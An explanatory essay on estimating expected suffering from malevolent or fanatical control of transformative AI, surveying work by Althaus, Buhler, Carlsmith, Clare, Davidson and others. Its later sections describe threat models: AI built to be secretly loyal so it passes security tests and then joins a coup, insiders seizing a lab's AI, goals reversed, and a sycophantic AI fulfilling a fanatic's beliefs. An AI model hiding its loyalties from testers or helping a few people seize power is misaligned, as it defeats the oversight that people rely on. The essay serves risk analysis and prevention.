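# Estimating the expected suffering from malevolent control of transformative AI

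## What is being estimated, and who has tried

The expected suffering from malevolent control of transformative AI has two factors, the probability that a cruel or fanatical person or group comes to control such AI and the amount of suffering that would follow if they did. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Expected suffering is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the suffering in each outcome multiplied by its probability. This is a weighted average rather than a forecast, and the most likely outcome may involve none of this suffering.

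If M stands for malevolent or fanatical control and S for the amount of suffering, the quantity is

P(M) × E[S | M],

where the second term is the average amount of suffering across all the ways in which such control could turn out. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a slightly different figure. The world would contain suffering under other rulers too, so malevolent control accounts only for the excess, P(M) × (E[S | M] − E[S | not M]). When the suffering under M is far greater than the suffering without it, the two figures nearly coincide.

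Control here means decisive control: enough power over advanced AI to settle what happens in the world, or in a large part of it, against the opposition of others. This definition covers both a unipolar world, with one dominant power, and a multipolar world, with several powers that none can overrule. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a February 2026 essay by David Althaus and co-authors including Clare Harris, considers a multipolar world that lasts indefinitely, with fanatics permanently in charge of some fraction of the universe. Which kind of world emerges may depend on takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The second factor depends heavily on lock-in, a state in which one set of values or rulers stays in place indefinitely, because suffering accumulates for as long as its cause lasts.

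### Malevolence and fanaticism

The term "malevolent" comes with a definition from personality psychology. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, built theirs on the Dark Tetrad, a group of four traits:

- Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality and an obsession with power or wealth.
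- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance, with an excessive need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt and empathy.
- Sadism is pleasure in inflicting pain on others.

The four traits tend to occur together, so some psychologists posit a single "dark factor" behind them. Each trait lies on a continuum, and plenty of people flatter a boss or enjoy a rival's small embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann call people malevolent only if they clearly show at least some of the traits to a highly elevated degree, such as someone who would enjoy watching torture. A clinical diagnosis is a poor substitute for this definition because clinicians mostly see people who have sought help or broken the law, and the cunning, self-controlled people who worry Althaus and Baumann most do neither. Any probability of "a malevolent person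 in control" therefore depends on where the estimator draws the line on these continuums.

Ideological fanaticism is a matter of belief rather than temperament. Althaus et al. (2026) define it by three traits that must all be present: absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. The danger is much lower if any one is missing. Someone with Nazi opinions but without the certainty could still change his mind, and hatred without willingness to use violence does little harm. Strong conviction alone does not qualify. Their example is Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and rejected violence.

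Fanatics can want others to suffer without enjoying cruelty, because they may believe in retributivism, the view that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Retributivists whose ideology counts every unbeliever as a wrongdoer would want to punish most of humanity. Althaus made this point in an earlier short note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*.

Malevolence and fanaticism also overlap. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link the dark traits to political extremism and support for violence, and the leaders of fanatical movements have often been extreme narcissists, while their followers were ordinary people in search of meaning. Adding the two probabilities therefore counts some people twice. If 10 in 100 possible controllers were malevolent, 10 in 100 were fanatical, and 5 in 100 were both, the sum would be 20 in 100, but only 15 in 100 would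 have at least one of the traits.

### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Researchers class the outcomes at issue as suffering risks, or s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses an earlier definition, "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Althaus, answering a reader of the 2026 essay, points out that even wild-animal suffering at its present scale on Earth is not an s-risk, because the definition requires vastly more suffering than the planet now holds. People killed some 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, and the number of suffering wild animals is larger still.

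Space settlement and digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could make such amounts of suffering possible. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could suffer. If it could, a ruler with enough computing power could create new victims in addition to those who already exist.

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by their cause, following a typology by Tobias Baumann. "Agential" suffering is caused on purpose, whether by a sadist, a retributivist, or an agent that carries out a threat in a conflict without wanting harm for its own sake. "Incidental" suffering is a by-product of some other aim, pursued with indifference to the harm. DiGiovanni's historical example is slavery, in which slaveholders wanted labour and mostly permitted the misery rather than sought it. Future examples could include vast numbers of digital minds forced to do the computing work of an interstellar civilisation,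 or scientific simulations so detailed that the creatures inside them can feel. Natural suffering arises without any agent's intervention, as it might among animals on distant planets.

The classes differ in how the suffering relates to an agent's aims, and some cases are borderline. If settlers spread wildlife to other planets, the animals would suffer from predators and disease as they do in nature, but DiGiovanni counts this suffering as incidental because the settlers put the animals there.

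A malevolent ruler could be responsible for every class of suffering by torturing enemies, forcing digital minds to work, and refusing to relieve pain that has natural causes. E[S | M] includes all of it. Indifferent rulers might also exploit digital minds or neglect animals, so the excess over other futures excludes the suffering they would have caused anyway.

### Why obedient AI is part of the problem

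Much AI safety research tries to make AI systems intent-aligned, meaning that they do what the person they serve wants, whether that is good or bad. Success would help with most dangers from AI, but it may be what makes the worst outcomes of malevolent control possible. Althaus and Baumann ask their readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with at least the breadth of human ability) and mind uploading (copying a mind onto a computer). Uploading would free the dictator from death, and nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

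Holden Karnofsky, in an interview that Althaus quotes in his earlier note, rejects the argument that a well-designed AI would serve what its owner would want on reflection and with better information, and that a tyrant who knew more would want something better. He says that some people intend to do nasty things and would still intend them if they knew more. He also doubts that it is sensible to aim for an AI that simply works out what is objectively best. Althaus adds reasons to think that reflection would change little. Fanatical ideologies forbid questioning and treat doubt as evil. Some people with dark traits would give up their urges if they could, but others regard empathy as weakness and approve of being as they are. Althaus does not say how many belong to each group.

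Misaligned AI also affects the estimate, though less directly. DiGiovanni notes that most goals an AI could have are indifferent to suffering, so most alignment failures would not produce an AI that aims to cause it. Malevolent owners make the exceptions more likely. Althaus and Baumann expect such owners to take more risks and skip precautions, and they worry that an AI might inherit its builders' readiness to make threats or unwillingness to compromise. Well-meaning owners can have such accidents too. DiGiovanni describes a language model that OpenAI meant to train to avoid outputs people rated badly, but a bug made the training reward exactly those outputs. The same mistake in a powerful system designed to take suffering into account could be disastrous, but it would belong in the comparison term, E[S | not M], because no malevolent person was in control.

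DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. A tyrant can use an obedient AI to cause great suffering, and roughly steering an AI's preferences, for instance away from destructive conflict, might prevent the worst outcomes even if full alignment proves too hard.

### The history of the question

The 2020 article by Althaus and Baumann argues that people who care about the long-term future should work on keeping malevolent individuals out of power. Its case for the danger is qualitative. Hitler, Mao and Stalin showed malevolent traits and presided over several of the worst atrocities in history, such people often reach high office, and advanced technology would let them do more harm. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great damage. They are only "somewhat confident" in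 the links they draw between malevolent leaders and broad risk factors such as war, extremism and loss of trust in institutions. The case for their proposals, which include better tests for dark traits that candidates for high office could not easily cheat, depends on the threat being serious but not on its exact size.

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, listed routes by which malevolent people might come to shape AGI. Its writer asked whether one could assign probabilities to the conditions involved and estimate the expected loss in each scenario. The post, which came out of a few weeks' work, gives no such estimates and includes the question in a list of research projects. The writer guessed that catastrophes of this kind are unlikely and that most of the expected harm probably lies in a few especially bad scenarios.

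The 2026 essay on fanaticism gives numbers for parts of the problem. Althaus and his co-authors study what powerful people value for its own sake, because they expect such values to matter more as technology improves. Deaths from infection and starvation have fallen greatly since 1800 as people learned to prevent them. In a civilisation with near-complete control over its surroundings, they argue, most remaining harm would be harm that somebody chose. They therefore counted intentional killings and found fanaticism among the main causes of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. For the same reason, they asked people in several countries whether evildoers deserve to suffer forever. The death tolls and survey answers are evidence about the values of past rulers and living people, but they provide little evidence about the chance that a person with such values will gain decisive control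 of AI, or about how much suffering would result.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the whole product. DiGiovanni comes closest to judging likelihood, but says only that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

### How a small probability can dominate

Expected suffering from malevolent control can be large even when the probability of such control is low. In an invented example with two possible futures, the ordinary one contains 1 unit of suffering and the one under malevolent control contains 10,000. Each row of the table shows how much each future adds to the expected total at a different probability of malevolent control.

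| Probability of malevolent control | Added by the ordinary future | Added by malevolent control | Share of the total due to malevolent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 0.1 | 9% |

If there is a 1 in 100 chance of a future with about 10,000 times as much suffering as the ordinary one, the ordinary future is 99 times as likely but contributes only about a hundredth of the expected suffering. A rare future contributes more than the ordinary one whenever it is worse by a larger factor than the odds against it, so at odds of 99 to 1 against, it must be more than 99 times as bad. DiGiovanni argues similarly for concentrating on the worst outcomes: the difference in suffering between a typical future and the worst ones may be many times the difference between a typical future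 and one with no suffering.

The same arithmetic applies within the malevolent case, because the 10,000 is itself an average. Suppose that 95 out of 100 malevolent regimes would cause 100 units of suffering each, and the other 5 would lock in conditions that cause 200,000 each. The average is just over 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 5. If the probability of malevolent control is 1 in 100, someone who considered only the more common kind of regime would estimate an expected total of about 2 units instead of about 102.

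## The chain of conditions that an estimate multiplies

Nobody can measure P(M), the probability of malevolent or fanatical control, or E[S | M], the average suffering under it. An estimator has to break them into smaller questions on which some evidence bears, and one way to do this is to follow the order of events. Someone gains decisive control of advanced AI, that person or group is malevolent or fanatical, they choose to cause suffering that lasts, and some amount of suffering follows. For one possible controller i and one dangerous type t, the contribution to expected suffering is

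P(Cᵢ) × P(t | Cᵢ) × P(L | Cᵢ, t) × E[A | Cᵢ, t, L].

Cᵢ means that controller i gains decisive control, L means that the controller chooses to cause lasting suffering, and A is the amount of suffering that results. The vertical bar means "given". The estimate sums these products over all possible controllers and types.

Possible controllers include heads of government, company executives, a military faction, or people who steal an AI system. Because malevolence and fanaticism overlap, the sum must treat malevolent only, fanatical only, and both as separate types. The second factor also depends on what i refers to. If i is a particular person, that person's character is more or less settled, and the probability reflects uncertainty about it. If i is an office, such as the presidency of some country in 2035, the probability must also account for uncertainty about who will hold it.

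In a multipolar world, where several controllers hold power at once, the estimator can still add their contributions, as long as each unit of suffering is counted under only one controller. The product omits suffering that a controller causes without choosing to make it lasting. A cruel ruler who never sets up anything lasting may still commit atrocities or neglect millions of beings in pain. A full estimate of E[S | M] therefore adds, for each controller, the probability that they do not choose lasting suffering multiplied by the amount of suffering they cause anyway.

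### Why each factor depends on the ones before it

The second factor is the chance that whoever gains control is malevolent, and the share of malevolent people in the population is the wrong number to use for it. Althaus and Baumann suggest that dark traits may help people gain power as well as make them want it. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates for control are malevolent, and each of the 5 is three times as likely to succeed as each of the others. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then 15 in 110, or about 14%, rather than 5%.

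How someone gained control also affects how likely they are to be a fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanatics are probably more willing than others to seize power by force, though perhaps only somewhat more, since ordinary ambition also leads to coups. A person who took control in a coup is therefore a little more likely to be a fanatic than one who gained it by running a successful company.

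The amount of suffering also depends on the earlier factors. Suppose half of dangerous controllers would have modest technology and the other half would have technology that creates digital minds cheaply. With modest technology, 10% choose lasting suffering and cause 10 units each. With the better technology, 50% choose it and cause 1,000 units each. The average probability is 30% and the average amount is 505 units, so multiplying the averages gives about 150 units. The correct figure is about 250, because most controllers who choose lasting suffering have the better technology, and the average amount among those who choose it is 835 units.

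### Routes from a malevolent person to a catastrophe

The product covers the case in which a cruel person has an obedient AI and decides what to do with it. Malevolence could lead to catastrophe in other ways, and *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) arranges them as a tree of conditions joined by "and" and "or". It follows up the 2023 forum post about whether anyone could put probabilities on such conditions. It gives no probabilities itself, but an estimator can use the tree to combine them by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or", subtracting any overlap.

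Buhler is concerned with AGI that values punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake. A system that destroyed humanity to make paperclips would not count. He distinguishes people who already have such preferences from people whose preferences are somewhat malevolent but could not cause a long-term catastrophe by themselves.

**An AI aligned with a malevolent person.** Here someone with the full-strength preferences makes an AI share them. Buhler imagines a leading laboratory with no bad intentions, AliceLab, which is close to deploying an AGI called Alice, and a malevolent rival, RedQueenLab, which may be no more than one person in a bedroom. RedQueenLab might develop AGI itself, having been a serious competitor all along. Or it might steal what it needs from AliceLab, buy it from a thief, or find it after a thief has published it. In all these cases its AI must also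 survive, because another AGI might overpower it immediately. Alternatively, the malevolent person might take over Alice. An important employee, or an official whose institution has power over the laboratory, could do this with authorised access, and an outsider could do it by corrupting the system beyond repair.

Some people propose that an AI should serve what its owner would want on reflection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", an early version of this idea, also imagines the owner as more like the person they wish to be. Buhler worries that this kind of extrapolation could turn milder preferences into catastrophic ones. Althaus and his co-authors explain how this might happen to a fanatic, whose ideal self may be more devout and zealous rather than more humble, and who may care more about seeing his beliefs vindicated than about finding out whether they are true. Reflection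 might make other people kinder, so the estimator needs the fraction of controllers whose values would get worse, and needs it only for AI systems that extrapolate.

**A misspecified copy of bad preferences.** An attempt to give an AI milder bad preferences could go wrong and produce something worse. Buhler's forum post argued that such errors are more dangerous than they look. A small mistake in copying good values might lose most of what is good, because good futures may depend on many details, but great suffering is less complicated, so a careless copy of bad preferences could still cause it. Whether it would depends on which part of the preferences the mistake damages. For example, an AI meant to punish its owner's enemies might instead maximise the number of convictions in a database, which would hurt nobody if the records were fake.

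Althaus and his co-authors describe a case in which the error makes things worse. A religious fanatic believes in hell but has never asked anyone to build one. An AI so sycophantic that it tries to make his beliefs come true might build one.

**An attack on a benign AI, or a copy with opposite values.** Instead of trying to align an AI with his own preferences, a person with milder preferences might reverse the sign of Alice's goals, so that it pursues whatever it was meant to avoid, or build a Red Queen that wants the opposite of what Alice wants. Buhler adds that Alice's original values must concern the welfare of others and give more weight to larger numbers of them, which rules out many systems. If Alice merely follows instructions, the reverse is an AI that disobeys, which could be dangerous but has no particular reason to create suffering. The likelihood of this route therefore depends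 partly on what values well-meaning developers choose.

In the routes that start from milder preferences, the controller never chooses lasting suffering, so a third factor in the product that covers only deliberate choice would leave those routes out. The factor should be the probability that lasting suffering comes about, whether because the controller wanted it, the AI inferred it from his values, or somebody made a mistake.

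Buhler separately considers **malevolence as a cause of conflict between AIs**, using the same tree but replacing the harmful preferences with conflict-seeking ones, such as spite or an unwillingness to forgive. A malevolent developer might pass these on to an AI or not bother to prevent them. Althaus and his co-authors expect fanaticism to worsen four of five common causes of war. Fanatics overestimate their chances of winning and refuse to bargain over sacred values. They tend to set up autocracies, whose leaders bear few of the costs of war, and others find it hard to trust their promises. Their threats are easy to believe, though, because someone who thinks you are evil seems more likely to hurt you than to keep a bargain. The fifth cause, uncertainty about an opponent's strength, seems largely unaffected.

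A product that begins with the probability of decisive control leaves out some of the suffering that malevolent people could cause through conflict. A malevolent power too weak to rule anything for long could still provoke a war in which other parties' AIs carry out terrible threats, so the estimate needs a separate term for this route. AIs might also develop conflict-seeking preferences in training with no malevolent person involved, because such preferences are sometimes an advantage in strategic situations. The term should therefore include only the additional conflict that malevolent people cause.

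Another 2023 forum post, on how to assess the dangerousness of malevolent actors, ranks people and groups by how dangerous their preferences are, their willingness to act on them, and their resources. In the product, willingness and resources mostly affect the chance of gaining control, while preferences mostly affect the controller's type and actions. The post notes that resources can change fastest, since a small extremist group might find a billionaire backer or steal a powerful AI overnight. It also lists cases in which people who are not malevolent do the crucial work, such as a group that publishes a model openly to share the benefits of AI, or an employee who leaks one out of fear of corporate power. An estimate that counted only malevolent actors who are well funded today would miss these cases.

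The post is less useful for ranking people by the suffering they might cause. Its most dangerous class contains preferences that would directly cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) if fully realised, such as wishes for human extinction or for certain values to last forever. A doomsday cult that kills everyone and a regime that torments its subjects forever both belong there, although the regime could cause vastly more suffering. The post also notes that some people want humanity to go extinct in order to prevent suffering. Buhler's tree has the same limitation, since preferences for death and for torment both satisfy its conditions. Anyone who takes a probability from either framework has to multiply it by the chance that the catastrophe is one of suffering.

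### A single chain or a division into outcomes

The best-known chain of conditions for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which estimates the probability that AI systems with objectives of their own would seize power from humanity by 2070. This is a different danger from malevolent control. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

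| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
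| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported about 5% and raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong humans, so his figure can't be used as the probability of malevolent control, or even as an upper limit on it.

Carlsmith's warnings about this method apply to any chain of conditions, including one about malevolent control. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give later ones too little probability. They may also hesitate to call anything nearly certain, which makes the product of a long chain too low. If someone assigns 90% to each of six premises that deserve 98%, the product is 53% when it should be 89%. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false, so Carlsmith called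 his estimate a lower bound. He tried rephrasing the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but doubted that this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking about the original six. A shorter argument can also hide conditions that all have to hold.

Buhler's tree shows why the existence of other routes matters so much here. The probabilities in the following table are invented.

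| Route | Someone is in a position to do it | The AI ends up with harmful aims | Lasting suffering follows | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malevolent person runs a leading project | 4% | 50% | 10% | 0.20% |
| A malevolent insider or official takes over another project's AI | 3% | 50% | 10% | 0.15% |
| A malevolent group steals an AI | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.10% |
| A person with milder preferences ends up with an AI that has worse ones | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.10% |

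An estimate that counted only the route in which a malevolent person runs a leading project would be 0.2%. That would be too low even if every number in the chain were right, because it leaves out the other routes. If no two routes can happen together, the total is 0.55%, almost three times as much. If they overlap, the total is between 0.2% and 0.55%, because a thief who later becomes head of a leading project should count only once.

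An estimate can avoid leaving out routes by starting with all the outcomes and dividing them into groups. A 2023 entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest started with a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The entrants divided the catastrophes into 16 groups according to how intense competition was, how quickly AI improved, whether one power or several emerged, and whether the AI was aligned. For each group, they judged how often humans would have lost control of the AI and how often the damage would be permanent. Adding up the groups gave a 5.7% chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one by other means, chiefly people misusing AI that they still controlled.

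A chain like Carlsmith's could not have produced the 6.0%, because it follows only one kind of failure. Dividing a fixed total also constrains the estimates, since a larger share for one kind of catastrophe means a smaller share for the others. But every result rises or falls with the starting figure. The entrants calculated it by multiplying two forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and then dividing by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070.

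The 6.0% combines rule by a small group that nobody can remove with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and a future locked into mediocre values. The entrants gave no separate figure for that rule, so the 6.0% is still not an estimate of malevolent control. The 17% also rests on a forecast that the world's population will fall by at least a tenth within five years. A regime that kept nearly everyone alive in misery would not meet that condition. The division is therefore exhaustive only for catastrophes that kill a great many people, and it leaves out such regimes, which matter a great deal for suffering.

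The sum over controllers combines the two methods by dividing futures according to who gains control and using a short chain of conditions within each branch. The division makes it harder to overlook a route to control. An estimator should still give some probability to controllers missing from the list, and to futures in which nobody gains decisive control or an AI takes it.

### Total and excess suffering

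The product gives the total suffering under a malevolent or fanatical controller. To find the excess over what an ordinary person with the same power would cause, the estimator replaces the amount in each branch with a difference:

E[S | Cᵢ, t] − E[S | Cᵢ, ordinary].

Suppose that a malevolent controller would cause 10,000 units of suffering and that the probability of such control is 1 in 100. The expected suffering from malevolent control is then 100 units. If an ordinary controller would cause 10 units, the expected excess over ordinary control is 99.9 units. If an ordinary controller would exploit digital minds so heavily as to cause 9,000 units, the expected excess is only 10.

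Writers on the subject do not always say whether they mean total expected suffering or the excess due to malevolent control. Althaus and his co-authors write that a malevolent fanatic with absolute power might create "orders of magnitude more suffering" than even flawed non-fanatics. This compares two controllers, so it is a claim about the excess. Elsewhere in the same essay they say that deliberate suffering plausibly dominates the total expected harm of the future. That claim covers harm from every source, including suffering that ordinary agents cause by carrying out threats. Someone could accept it and still think that malevolent rulers add little, if ordinary rulers would make and carry out similar threats.

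Althaus and Baumann come closer to addressing the excess because they ask what difference a leader's character makes. They contrast Hitler, Mao and Stalin with people who rose within fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. They accept that many wars and atrocities would happen without malevolent leaders, and that the long-term effects of the dictators they discuss are difficult or impossible to assess because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

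Buhler's forum post is also about the excess, meaning the value the world would lose because of malevolence specifically. But lost value includes happiness that never comes about, so a regime that painlessly killed everyone could cause a very large loss by his measure while adding little suffering. His breakdown of conditions covers only whether a catastrophe happens, and Carlsmith's estimate and the contest entry likewise give probabilities of catastrophe but no amounts of suffering.

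The excess for the same tyrant can vary, because the right comparison depends on the decision at hand. If a personality test keeps a malevolent candidate from running an AI project, the comparison is with the likely replacement, who might be malevolent too. If a law prevents anyone from gaining decisive control, the comparison is with a future in which many people share power. That future might contain less suffering than rule by one ordinary person, or more if those people fight each other.

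## How likely a person or small group is to gain decisive control of advanced AI

The first factor in the product, P(Cᵢ), is the probability that a given person or small group gains decisive control, whatever their character. Global power is still widely dispersed. Hadshar (2025) notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it, although almost 6 billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of P(Cᵢ). Estimates of the probability of related events, such as a coup carried out with AI or a world dictatorship that lasts a thousand years, range from 1 in 30,000 to almost 1 in 5.

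### How AI could let a few people take power

Someone who wants to seize a country by force needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders or at least stay in their barracks, officials have to keep the state running, and the public has to keep working. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could free plotters from this dependence, even in established democracies.

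The simplest way to gain such control is to replace the people who might refuse orders. A head of state or a general could hand the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems that obey only him. Each step might have a respectable purpose, such as saving soldiers' lives or cutting costs, but would leave fewer people able to refuse. The danger depends on whose orders the systems put first. Robot soldiers that refused illegal orders would still limit their commander's power, perhaps more reliably than human soldiers do.

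People who build AI could also make it secretly loyal to themselves. The paper's example is a military robot that passes every security test and then takes part in a coup once the army has deployed it. The army may have insisted on a system that obeys the constitution, and may believe it has one. Testers can observe only how a system behaves during the tests, and a secretly loyal system would serve its makers by behaving well until the tests are over.

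Finally, a few people inside a company or government might have the strongest systems to themselves for a time. They could use these systems to design weapons, break into computer networks, plan strategy or persuade the public, gaining power until they could stage a coup. Their chance of success depends on how far the strongest system is ahead of the next one. They could do much less with a month's lead over several competitors than with a lead of years.

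Some routes to control involve no coup. In an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most money wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people read and believe. The public goes along with this because it is getting rich. Existing autocrats would only have to stay in office to gain control if their country led the world in AI.

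All these routes have obstacles. Rival states and companies also have AI, and new technology can help people organise resistance as well as help rulers suppress it. Laws and company rules could keep any one person from commanding the strongest systems, but Hadshar warns in a profile for 80,000 Hours that people in authority might remove these protections when they become inconvenient.

### Estimates of lasting totalitarian rule

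The oldest published figure is from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He called this a guess, but offered it because a number lets other people see exactly where they disagree, and because someone who has stated a probability has to revise it when relevant evidence appears.

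Caplan also gave the probability under several conditions, including 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. If every future were one or the other, a 20% chance of a single world state would give 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 5%, which is his overall estimate. Futures in which the number of countries falls but stays above one also carry some risk, so his implied chance of a single world state is at most about 20%. On Econlib (2008), an economics site, he warned that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. The same objection would apply to plans to put advanced AI under one international authority.

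AI is central to Stephen Clare's estimate in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Clare starts with why past totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Other regimes weakened through internal resistance or changed after a leader died. AI might remove each of these causes by giving one state an overwhelming military lead, detecting dissidents early, and continuing to pursue a dictator's goals after his death. An AI can be copied to new machines without error, so its goals need not drift as those of human successors do.

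Clare then multiplies three probabilities for roughly the next century:

- 25% that technology makes it possible to entrench a regime;
- 25% that a leader or group tries to do it;
- 5% that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3%. Clare is very unsure of all three numbers and invites readers to substitute their own. The second, 25%, looks low. Clare himself recounts that Kim Il-sung funded research into longer life and received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on life extension research that produced a yogurt drink. If a technology could keep a regime in power forever, and about half the world's countries were still autocracies, it would be surprising if nobody tried to use it. Raising the second number to 75% raises the product to about 0.9%.

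The last number, 5%, matters more, and Clare set it low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus doubts that it would. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent today. Other countries might also decide that stopping a distant tyranny was not worth a war. Someone who accepted these arguments might raise the last number to 20%. With the change to the second number, that would bring the product to almost 4%, more than ten times Clare's figure.

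Clare's own estimate has changed by a larger factor. An earlier version of the article put the probability that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of 0.3%. The earlier figure included a factor of 1% for the chance that such a regime could last forever, which is enough to account for the difference. Anyone who quotes either number without its definition could be wrong by a factor of 100.

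Caplan's and Clare's estimates of the risk of stable totalitarianism are much closer than they first appear, because they cover different periods. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, Clare puts the risk at much less than 1% and notes that others have put it as high as 5%. Caplan's 5% covers a thousand years, while Clare's 0.3% covers about one hundred. If Caplan's risk were the same in every century, it would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to Clare's figure. However, Caplan did not think the risk was constant, since he expected world government to emerge gradually over a few centuries.

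Althaus estimates a probability of "perhaps even more than 1%" that some totalitarian or fanatical regime will end up ruling more than a trivial part of the universe, with suffering on an astronomical scale that never ends, though he adds that he has not thought about the figure much. This estimate already accounts for the regime's character and its choice of lasting suffering, so using it as P(Cᵢ) and then multiplying by the chance that the controller is a fanatic would count fanaticism twice.

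### The survey of 272 experts

The most recent and highest figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert considered those within their expertise and, for each one, divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period from late 2025 to late 2030.

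For "power centralization", the experts gave an average probability of catastrophic harm of 18% if governments and companies carry on as they are, and 11% if they take pragmatic and cost-effective precautions. The definitions do not support reading the 18% as the chance that somebody takes over the world by 2030.

The risk that the experts rated covers any concentration of power and resources through AI that leads to unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality, even if nobody gains decisive control. The threshold for catastrophe is also low for this report's purpose. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial loss, about a thousandth of annual world output. A handful of companies could cause a loss that large by using AI to overcharge their customers.

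Catastrophic harm also includes global democratic collapse and authoritarian lock-in, which are much closer to decisive control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in may belong in the same category as more than 100 million deaths rather than one million, and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind when they answered. Lock-in could therefore account for most of the 18% or hardly any of it.

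Other answers in the survey suggest that the experts understood catastrophe broadly. They put the five-year chance of catastrophic harm from false or misleading information at 12.8%, and the chance was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies. The published interval for power centralization, 12.1% to 24.8%, reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

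The comparison between risks is more informative than the level of any one estimate. When the experts assumed sensible precautions, their figure for reckless competition between AI developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. The figure for concentrated power fell much less, to 11%. One expert said that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is dispersed today because economies and states need people's labour and consent, and that it may become less dispersed as AI replaces them. Davidson and his co-authors make a similar argument about soldiers, but the change they describe is faster.

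Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their threshold was 800 million deaths, so these estimates don't cover a takeover that killed fewer people. Forecasting platforms have many questions about when powerful AI will arrive, but none seems to be directly about whether a few people will control it.

### Coups, past and future

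Tom Davidson of the Forethought Institute has put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at roughly 10%, compared with perhaps 2% without AI, according to an interviewer's summary of his views. The 2% makes sense only for powerful and fairly stable countries, because there is a coup somewhere in the world in most years. Davidson discusses the argument at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an episode of an AI safety research podcast.

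Historical coups are hard to use as a check on the 10% figure. Roughly half of the coup attempts since 1950 succeeded, and most took place in poor or unstable countries. Applying the rate for all countries to the United States would therefore give far too high an estimate, and there are almost no cases to count in rich, long-established democracies.

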